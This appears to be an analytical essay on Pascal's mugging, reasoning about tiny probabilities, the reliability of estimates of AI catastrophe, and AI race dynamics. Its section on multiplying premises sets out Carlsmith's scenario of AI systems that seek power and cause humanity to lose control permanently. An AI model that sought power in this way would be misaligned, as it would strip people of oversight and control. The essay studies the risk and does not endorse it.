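Infinite payoffs also cause problems for reckless people, as Tomi Francis explains in a *Summary* of the paper. They will give up any finite number of happy years for the slightest chance of infinitely many. They will do the same for the St. Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and the player gets 2ⁿ happy years for n heads. Each possible number of heads adds half a year to the expected total, so the total is infinite. But every outcome is finite, so the player is certain to get a result worth less than the gamble itself.

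### Putting a ceiling on value

The most natural way to be timid is to hold that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose *x* years of happy life have a value of *x* ÷ (*x* + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The devil's first six trades raise the expected value from 0.001 to 0.9930. The seventh would lower it to 0.9929, because ten million years are worth only slightly more than one million, too little to make up for the added risk. Someone with these values would stop after six trades with a 99.4% chance of a million years, which seems sensible. They would also keep their wallet, since even a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of a perfect outcome is worth far less to them than one happy day.

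A ceiling is harder to defend when the payoff is other people's lives. Suppose it leads someone to prefer a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a rescue machine that saves 1,000 people but runs only if a golden ticket is drawn in a raffle, which has a 10% chance of happening. A redesign lets the machine save 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred when it runs, it malfunctions and saves 999. The next redesign saves 100,000, or 998 after a malfunction. Each change is surely an improvement. After 1,000 of them, the machine saves a colossal number of people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions, so its chance of saving anyone is now 9.9%. A person who approved every redesign has therefore accepted a gamble that their original preference rules out.

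A ceiling on total value also makes the importance of helping people here depend on events far away. If remote galaxies contain enough happy lives to bring the total close to the limit, then greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would add almost nothing. That is very hard to believe. A corresponding limit on how bad things can get is also very hard to believe, because additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

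### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019, and it justifies refusing the mugger. But Beckstead and Thomas call the common version "fatally flawed", because an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different decades, each with a minute probability, so someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole prospect.

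As a repair, Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring the best and worst extremes of a gamble, such as the top and bottom one in a million, except to break ties. This avoids the problem of description, but they find it leads to an especially extreme form of timidity.

Small risks also add up. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries a risk of injury of about 8 in a million. A person who ignored risks below 1 in 100,000 would never look. Crossing one road a day this way for eighty years would give them about a 20% chance of injury. To avoid this, they would have to apply the threshold to the whole habit instead of each crossing, and then decide which actions to group together.

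Kosonen considers one kind of money pump an especially difficult challenge for people who discount small probabilities. It exploits violations of independence, the principle that if you prefer X to Y, you should still prefer it when both depend on the same prior event. Suppose Ann ignores any chance below one in a million. She prefers X, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a trillion dollars, to Y, a certain $1,000. Then suppose she gets X only if a draw with a 1% chance succeeds. Her chance of the trillion is now 1 in 10 million, which she treats as zero, so she pays a dollar to make Y the prize instead. If the draw succeeds, X is again a 1 in 100,000 chance, and she pays another dollar to switch back. Whether or not the draw succeeds, she ends up poorer than if she had done nothing.

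Ann could protect herself by resolving beforehand not to switch back. But if the draw succeeded, she would have to turn down a bet she now considers excellent.

### The Muggle's mistake

The economist Robin Hanson proposed changing the prior instead of the decision rule. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of others. If a googolplex of people exist and at most a hundred of them could hold such a position, the prior probability of being one of them is at most a hundred in a googolplex. This leverage penalty, as Yudkowsky calls it, shrinks the probability in proportion to the promised payoff, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Yudkowsky thinks the reasoning can also apply to points in a chain of causes. It would probably have to in order to cover Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to one man.

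The penalty may seem to rule out the idea that people alive today could affect a vast future. Yudkowsky checks this with a loose estimate of 10^80 centuries of life still to come, set against the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior chance of being one of those humans, with so much depending on them, at around 10^-68. It takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome that, and he reckons that a person's eyes deliver about a million bits a second. Looking around a room is enough, provided that hardly anyone except humans on Earth has experiences like these. (If future civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, the evidence is weaker.)

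When a googolplex of lives is at stake, no such evidence is available. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky after a first refusal, but the person he is trying to persuade, called the Muggle, still refuses. Starting from a probability of one in a googolplex, the Muggle needs about a googol bits of evidence, and a century of eyesight at a million bits a second supplies only about 3 × 10^15. A few days later, a colleague shows the Muggle simple equations that fit all the astronomical data on dark energy. The Muggle rejects them too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex of people.

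A prior can be very low without being dogmatic. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^-30, yet people rightly believe it occurred once they have watched the tosses. But nothing a human could observe would overcome the Muggle's prior, which makes the dismissal unfalsifiable in practice. The mugging is unfalsifiable too, because if new evidence makes the mugger's story a million times less likely, he can promise a million times more, and paying him still has the higher expected value. People who dismiss an AI catastrophe or an AI utopia as too improbable for any evidence to matter are making the Muggle's mistake.

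The leverage penalty doesn't have to lead there. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to a billion/N, where N is the number of lives promised, so paying five dollars saves an expected billion lives. The value of paying now depends only on the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky still finds this suspicious, because the person pays while insisting that the money will almost certainly do no good. He thinks he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong, but only if the sky really opened, not if the mugger merely asked him to imagine it. Yudkowsky presents the penalty as his best current idea, says it must be combined with the older penalty for complexity, and calls the problem wide open.

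Another reason to wait for evidence is that acting on every unsupported claim can use up the resources needed for a true one. *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, an essay critical of AI "doomsaying", describes a world that pays every con artist who claims to be an alien and soon has nothing left for a real alien in need of help.

### Doing without a formula

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, suggests that people faced with the devil's tickets can stop using formal decision theory. He regards it as a model with a limited range, and notes that physicists use both general relativity and quantum mechanics without having reconciled them. He argues that it is rational to disregard the formulas below some level of probability, though nobody can say exactly where that level is.

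The philosopher Richard Chappell objects in the comments that anyone disposed to give some answer to each of the devil's offers will turn out to be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not they use a formula. Schwitzgebel replies that he needn't commit himself in advance, because a credible offer of 10^500 years of life would upset his picture of the world so badly that he can't say now what answer would be reasonable.

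This attitude is reasonable for offers from the devil. It helps much less with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster, where people have to decide whether the formula still applies. A critic who says an argument about AI falls outside the formula's range needs a reason for drawing the line there, because a vague boundary could be used to exclude any conclusion the critic dislikes.

### The case for long shots

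Some philosophers conclude that people should accept long shots, a view called fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson defended it at length in 2022. Tarsney (2023) says in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that such arguments rely on assumptions about people's attitudes to risk or on separability, which is roughly the idea that parts of the world a choice can't affect shouldn't change which option is better. The remote galaxies example shows why separability is attractive.

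Tarsney's own argument needs weaker assumptions. He first distinguishes small probabilities from small changes in probability. A single vote very slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. Work on reducing the risk of extinction is similar, since humanity may well survive without any one person's help. Tarsney thinks that anyone uneasy about betting on a tiny probability will be just as uneasy about spending resources on a tiny change in probability, so a rule against fanaticism has to cover both.

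Suppose the rule is that saving one more person for certain is always better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of improving the outcome, however large the improvement. Now suppose a raffle with 1,000 equally likely numbers decides how many people a rescue will save.

| | Saved if number 1 wins | Saved if number 2 wins | Saved if number 1,000 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
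| After step 1 | 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 2 | 1,003 |
| After step 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each step adds one life whichever number wins, then subtracts 1,001 lives from the outcome for one number, a different one each time. Under the rule, every step is an improvement. After 1,000 steps, though, the rescue is certain to save only 1,000 people, down from 1,001 at the start. Anyone who keeps the rule must therefore accept circular preferences. Tarsney admits that the circle can be very long. Someone who ignores only changes below 1 in 10^15 would have to go through at least that many steps, so they would be difficult to exploit.

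A ceiling on value doesn't prevent fanaticism about small changes either. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, the world will probably end up near the ceiling, where saving one more life adds almost no value. Someone who accepts such a ceiling might then prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain.

Tarsney doesn't conclude that people must take long shots. He needs more contentious premises to support even a weak form of fanaticism, including that people must be able to rank every pair of options. He suggests that those who find fanaticism implausible drop that premise and accept that they have no settled preference in some of these cases.

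### Is the case for acting on AI risk Pascalian?

Some arguments about humanity's future are clearly Pascalian. Tarsney quotes a 2013 calculation in which Bostrom estimated that an interstellar civilization could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. Bostrom gave this figure only a 1% chance of being right. Even so, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth 10^30 expected lives (10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20). *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) builds a new mugging out of such reasoning, in which the mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic.

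Optimists can also justify a small chance of success by promising a larger payoff. In Bostrom's simplest model, if superintelligence would let people live 1,400 years instead of 40, launching it is worthwhile when the chance of survival is above about 3%. Promising a trillion years would lower that threshold to 1 in 25 billion, without any new evidence about the safety of AI.

People who work on AI safety usually give much larger probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports answers such as 10%, 20% or 50% from some of them when its author asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade. Its own estimate is about 1%, close to the proportion of Americans in prison or of people with red hair, and people routinely reason about proportions like these. A sceptic who thinks even 1% is far too high is disputing the estimate, not the way of deciding. *High-stakes uncertainty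 warrants caution and research* criticises philosophers who dismiss AI risk for often leaving unclear whether they think the probability is negligible or that people should ignore it even if it isn't.

Lewis argues that much smaller probabilities are still not Pascalian. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Pilots still train for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off, although most will never see one. Astronomers look for asteroids that could devastate the planet, and Lewis puts the rate of such impacts at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. Few people think that the pilots or the astronomers are reasoning in a Pascalian way. Lewis proposes one in a million as a conservative threshold above which nobody should raise the Pascalian objection. A chance of 1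 in 10 billion seems "reasonably pascalian" to him.

The examples show that people accept such precautions, but not that all of them are worth the money. Lewis concedes this, and says that any wasteful ones are wasteful because their costs exceed their expected benefits. Safety engineers can also calculate the risk from a long record of flights, while AI forecasters have no comparable record.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about AI, but he also rejects arguments from tiny probabilities. In *Pascal's Muggle* he regrets coining the name "Pascal's mugging", because people began using it for any argument with high stakes, even when the probability wasn't low. He expects people living before superintelligence arrives to find medium-sized chances of affecting the future, which would leave them no reason to chase tiny ones.

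A high risk of catastrophe doesn't settle whether a tiny chance of preventing it should decide what we do. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the chance that the stranger can affect the toss is tiny. Thornley argues that what matters is the probability that your own action makes the difference. He doesn't think this makes AI safety a mugging, since few people will decide how AI develops and most of his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from one of them.

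Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 5%, and that one person's career would lower it by 50 in a million, to 4.995%. The table counts only the eight billion people now alive.

| Action | Reduction in the risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| A society removes half the risk | 2.5 in 100 | 200 million |
| One person's career | 50 in a million | 400,000 |
| A much less influential career | 1 in a billion | 8 |
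| A negligible influence | 1 in 10^15 | 0.000008 |

A change of 50 in a million is fifty times Lewis's threshold, so this career isn't a Pascalian bet. A 1 in a billion change is below the threshold, but it would still save more lives in expectation than most people ever do. The change in the last row could justify a career only if we counted an astronomical number of future people, and then Thornley's comparison with the mugger is fair.

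A reduction of 50 in a million is a lot for one person to achieve, since a thousand people who each achieved it would eliminate the whole 5% risk. If 10,000 people shared equally in eliminating it, each would account for 5 in a million. Any chance that an action causes a catastrophe also has to be subtracted from the chance that it prevents one. One of Thornley's readers pointed out that people in the field believe some respected projects are making catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which. An action with a 60 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 10 in a million chance of causing one reduces the risk by 50 in a million. If the two chances are equal, the action has no expected benefit, however large the stakes.

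Other readers replied that the argument is usually about what a government or society should do, not about an individual's choice of career. A society deciding whether to regulate AI companies or fund safety research isn't in the position of the person in the alley. If it can halve a 5% risk, it has a one-in-forty chance of changing the outcome, and governments routinely prepare for less likely disasters. This reply assumes that a society can reduce the risk, which is more plausible than assuming that one person can. The assumption still needs evidence, because Jones's recommended spending depended heavily on his effectiveness factor.

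Tarsney's raffle supports the reply in another way. A society acts through many people, each of whom changes the risk very little. If they all refused to act because their own contributions were too small, they would leave in place a risk they could have removed together. Someone deciding whether to join them can reasonably decline because the work would take too much time or money, because others would do it anyway, or because it might backfire, but not just because their own effect on the risk would be small.

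## How far can an estimated probability of catastrophe be trusted?

Whether an argument about AI is Pascalian depends on the probability it assigns to a catastrophe. People have to estimate that probability by reasoning, because they can't get it by counting past AI catastrophes. Their reasoning may contain a mistake, and their estimate usually doesn't account for that possibility.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to put it back. An expert who calculates the chance of a disaster has really calculated the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument, and read the upright bar as "given":

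P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, and 99.99% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the argument put the risk at one in a trillion instead, with the other figures unchanged, the total would hardly change.

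Most arguments have a greater than 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers would still not be retracted. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out how one isotope of lithium would react.

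One of the safety arguments for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk of its destroying the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, it would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. The argument was in fact flawed, because it treated the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, even though observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion per year, which still supported the original conclusion.

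*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No single argument can justify that much confidence. Mangano's written analysis with Steven Giddings is easier to defend because it contains three arguments, each needed only if the earlier ones fail. The last is that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail only one time in a million.

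The formula limits confidence in doom as well as confidence in safety.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 | 20% | 92% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.99% |
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 1% | 5.5% |

Someone who would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% without their argument, but puts it at 99.9% with it, must believe the argument has less than a 1 in 800 chance of being wrong, and few arguments about the future of technology deserve that much confidence.

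Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters for moderate estimates such as 10%, which is true when the argument is as reliable as those in physics (third row). Arguments about AI are much less reliable, and in the fourth row the correction nearly halves the estimate. The result then depends heavily on the risk if the argument is flawed. That risk is the hardest number to estimate because it is whatever a person would believe without the argument.

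The formula matters only where there is some reason to think that one choice is riskier than the other, so it does not rule out every action just because no safety argument is perfect. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

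Estimates of how much good an action would do need a similar correction. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares two restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and the other has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would rightly choose the second. The website BeerAdvocate corrects for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under its formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

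Where there are no reviews to count, Karnofsky uses two normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. The prior describes how much good actions of this kind usually do, and the other curve describes the error in the estimate. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out how to combine them. The adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

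adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

If a prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of 100 has a standard deviation of 100, the adjusted value is (1 + 0.01) ÷ (1 + 0.0001), or about 1.01. An estimate a hundred times the prior mean therefore raises expectations by only 1%. If the claim and its error both grow to 1,000, the adjusted value falls to about 1.001, so Pascal's mugger gains nothing by promising more. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common habit of assuming that a rough estimate has a 99.99% chance of being worthless. That seemingly cautious assumption still leaves a ten-thousandth of the claim, which can be as large as the mugger likes.

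Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should adjust their estimates, but denied that a normal prior suits the mugger or the disasters in his own paper. In the example above, a true value of 100 lies 99 standard deviations above the mean, so the normal prior makes a value near 100 about 10^2,128 times less likely than a value near 1. Experience of ordinary actions can't justify such odds. Some health programs in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich countries.

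A fat-tailed prior treats extreme values as rare but not practically impossible. As a crude example, suppose one action in 100 is worth 100 and the rest are worth 1. The average value is then 1.99 before we see any estimate.

| Standard deviation of the error in an estimate of 100 | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, one action in 100 worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 7.6 |
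| 20 | 1.25 | 99.95 |

Both priors heavily discount the roughest estimate, so Karnofsky's warning about rough guesses survives the change. But an estimate five times as large as its own error almost completely convinces someone with the second prior, while it barely moves someone with the normal prior, who makes a milder form of the Muggle's mistake. If the second prior's tail is too fat, however, the average becomes infinite and the mugger's argument works again.

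People therefore need to say where their prior comes from. A commenter, David Barry, took a charity with an estimated cost of $100 per life saved and assumed that it was among the best 5%. The typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of similar charities differ ten-thousandfold in cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they differ tenfold. An AI safety project raises the same problem, since it could be grouped with charities in general or with successful efforts to prevent disasters, such as asteroid tracking. People may also count the same doubt twice, because whoever made the estimate may already have lowered it to allow for how rarely such projects succeed.

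### Multiplying the premises

Many estimates of AI risk come from splitting a catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first circulated in 2021. It considers AI systems that can plan, understand their own situation and outperform people at important tasks. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises hold.

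| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
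| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%, an estimate he had raised to over 10% by May 2022. When he used lower and higher figures that he could also take seriously, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so modest disagreements about each step compound into a large one about the total.

Writing out the steps protects people from the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable. If each of six steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is about 26%.

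Yudkowsky warns of the opposite mistake, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver put his chances at 2%, about the same as tossing six heads in a row, but Trump won.

Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), says the main error is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. A forecaster judging the fourth stage of Trump's run for the nomination has to assume that Trump survived the first three, in which case the forecaster's original opinion of him was probably wrong. People who have read about overconfidence are also reluctant to give high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination in late March 2016, which required about 80% for winning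 enough delegates and 90% for then surviving the convention. If the right probability for each of six stages is 95% and a cautious forecaster writes 80%, the estimate for passing all six drops from 74% to 26%.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so he formally avoids the main error, but the conditions are still hard to imagine properly. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people would have learned that their safeguards were worse than they thought, which is a reason to raise his fifth probability, but they would also have had a very clear warning, which might justify lowering it. Carlsmith tried regrouping his argument into three premises and again got about 5%, but he doubted that this removed much bias because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six.

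Listing many separate routes to disaster can also inflate the estimated probability, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains. If someone lists ten independent routes and gives each a seemingly small 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 40%. At 1% each, it is under 10%.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying us, or we reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. For the risk to be 1 in 1,000, each would need about an 82% chance. They argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out significant risk.

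Their approach usefully makes optimists state their own premises, but it still has the problem of stages. An optimist who listed ten protections, each with a 50% chance of failing, would also reach about 1 in 1,000. And one cause can defeat several protections at once. For example, a race between companies can undermine both a ban and careful oversight.

A probability calculated by multiplying factors also covers only the route to catastrophe that those factors describe. Carlsmith's 5% leaves out people using obedient AI to do terrible things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that one universal list of factors hides differences between mechanisms, and it separately counts cases where humanity loses control gradually, without any single catastrophe. Multiplying the factors also adds no evidence. The four factors in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) are, by its own account, rough guesses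 loosely based on experts' narratives and their private estimates of the total, so multiplying them gives a reader little new reason to believe the total.

### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. The first is to look at similar past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. The third is personal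 judgment, which they regard as guesswork when there is so little evidence.

A good forecasting record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of small risks can be trusted. In a thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows them too but never answers below 1%. The second can overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But the two differ on only about one question in 100, and the exaggeration adds at most 0.0001 to the Brier score on any of those. It would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which rewards unsure forecasters for exaggerating small risks.

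Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. A government that restricts AI, for example by stopping companies from releasing models openly, burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the rule. It owes them an explanation based on more than experts' feeling that the probability is about 10%.

This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but a weaker one for ignoring the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the fatal 1986 launch without any large statistical trials. When doing nothing is also an option, officials have to rely on rough and disputed judgments whatever they decide.

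One reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor also make confident forecasts. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. This is a forecast about an unprecedented situation too, so it needs the same support as the ones they criticise. They recommend policies that suit a range of risks and do some good even if the danger is negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the danger is high, and there seems to be no good reason.

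Another reader pointed out that any probability of AI catastrophe includes some assumption about what people will do to prevent it, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't fix. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk of extinction near zero, but deflection would still be necessary. Officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk, so they need at least two probabilities, one with the policy and one without.

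### The die with three hidden faces

Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than one number. His paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, begins with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? | 1/6 | One face certainly has a star |
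| How likely is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible faces has a star |
| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 | Only two faces certainly have none |

Lohn calls the first answer Belief and the third Plausibility, terms from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. The difference between them measures ignorance, and it would be zero if you could see every face.

An expert can report three numbers that add up to one: the certainty of catastrophe, the certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who reports no ignorance (0.25, 0.75, 0) and one who reports almost total ignorance (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) therefore both have a probability of 25%. Lohn applies this to two groups of forecasters whose probabilities of human extinction from AI were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have the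 same certainty of catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about how much evidence there is against it, but nobody asked them for the three numbers.

What experts mean by their numbers also affects how to combine them. Suppose two independent experts put catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If each means that this much of the evidence supports catastrophe and the rest is unknown, their combined Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. If each instead assigns the rest to safety, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, and another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability. He would keep asking experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

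High Plausibility is easy to get. Anyone who knows nothing about a subject must call every outcome fully plausible, including a catastrophe and a golden age. A range from 0 to 100% excludes nothing, so no observation could count against it. A range becomes informative when people say what would narrow it. If turning over one hidden face of the die reveals a star, Belief rises from 1/6 to 2/6. If the face is blank, Plausibility falls from 4/6 to 3/6. For AI, the equivalent of a hidden face might be the question of whether a safeguard that works on today's models still works on more capable ones.

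### Deciding with a range

A range can also show which decisions depend on the disputed probability. Valuing each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, the figure Jones used, puts $3.4 quadrillion at stake. The costs and effects of the two policies below are invented.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth the cost if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | $10 billion | One tenth | 1 in 34,000 |
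| A long halt to AI development | $10 trillion | Half | 0.6% |

If the risk lies somewhere between 0.1% and 25%, the testing is justified throughout the range, so there is no need to argue further about the exact figure before approving it. The halt is justified at 25% but not at 0.1%, so evidence about the risk would be valuable in deciding on it. An official given only a single estimate of 3% would approve both policies without learning that the case for the halt is far less secure.

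If people can say which parts of a range are more likely, they can calculate an average, but it may not describe any world that they expect. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, uses distributions instead of single figures for each step, and warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty is this wide. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The average is about 3.1%, roughly thirty times the most likely value. The 0.1% is the better guide to what the world is probably like, but someone who has to choose a policy before finding out, and who goes by expected value, should use the 3.1%.

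When people can't assign any weights to the estimates in the range, expected value gives no single answer and they need another rule. A popular one is to prepare for the worst estimate, but halting AI also has a worst case. If advanced AI might cure most diseases, applying the same rule to the deaths caused by delay could favor developing it faster. People who apply the rule only to the danger they already fear have made their decision before looking at the range.

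## What would show that AI gives one actor a decisive strategic advantage?

Some American officials and AI executives think the worst outcome would be for China to build the most powerful AI first, and they conclude that the United States should race to beat it. Their argument relies on what Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", according to Bostrom's definition as quoted by Mateusz in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis.

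Two essays from 2024 did the most to spread the argument. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage". One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, calls the military advantage from superintelligence "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* recommends that a coalition of democracies seek "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that support it. In January 2025 Amodei defended export controls on AI chips with similar reasoning. He argued that if China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful AI for a time, and they might then make their lead permanent because AI can help build better AI.

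If the leader wins everything, racing seems justified despite almost any downsides. This argument depends on five conditions. One country must have a lead in AI. AI must speed up AI research, and the lead must grow as a result. The leader must be able to turn better AI into military or economic power. Its rivals must be unable to copy the AI, sabotage it or deter the leader from using it.

Racing is also worthwhile only if the chance that it changes who wins outweighs the danger it adds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI offers anyone a decisive advantage, and racing would raise America's chance of getting it first from 60% to 80%. Racing then has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of changing who wins. If losing control of AI would be as bad as a Chinese victory, racing is not worthwhile if it raises the chance of losing control by more than 4 percentage points. Enormous stakes are not by themselves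 a reason to race, because the stakes of losing control are enormous too.

An American race to build AGI could also persuade the Chinese government to seek a decisive advantage, even if it had not planned to. A commission that advises Congress on China has recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government intends to use AGI to gain such an advantage.

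### How much a lead is worth

A lead of a few months sounds small, but the leader may get a lot of research done in that time:

progress gained = length of the lead × speed of research compared with normal

If AI triples the speed of the leader's research, a four-month lead gives the leader a year's worth of ordinary progress before its rival reaches the point where the leader started. If AI makes the research thirty times faster, the same lead gives it ten years' worth.

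| Speed of the leader's research | Progress during a four-month lead | Progress during a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 9 months |
| 2 times normal | 8 months | 1.5 years |
| 3 times normal | 1 year | 2.25 years |
| 30 times normal | 10 years | 22.5 years |

The table assumes that the rival's research stays at normal speed. If the rival's own AI doubles that speed, the rival does the missing four months of work in two months, and a leader working at triple speed makes six months of progress in that time instead of a year's.

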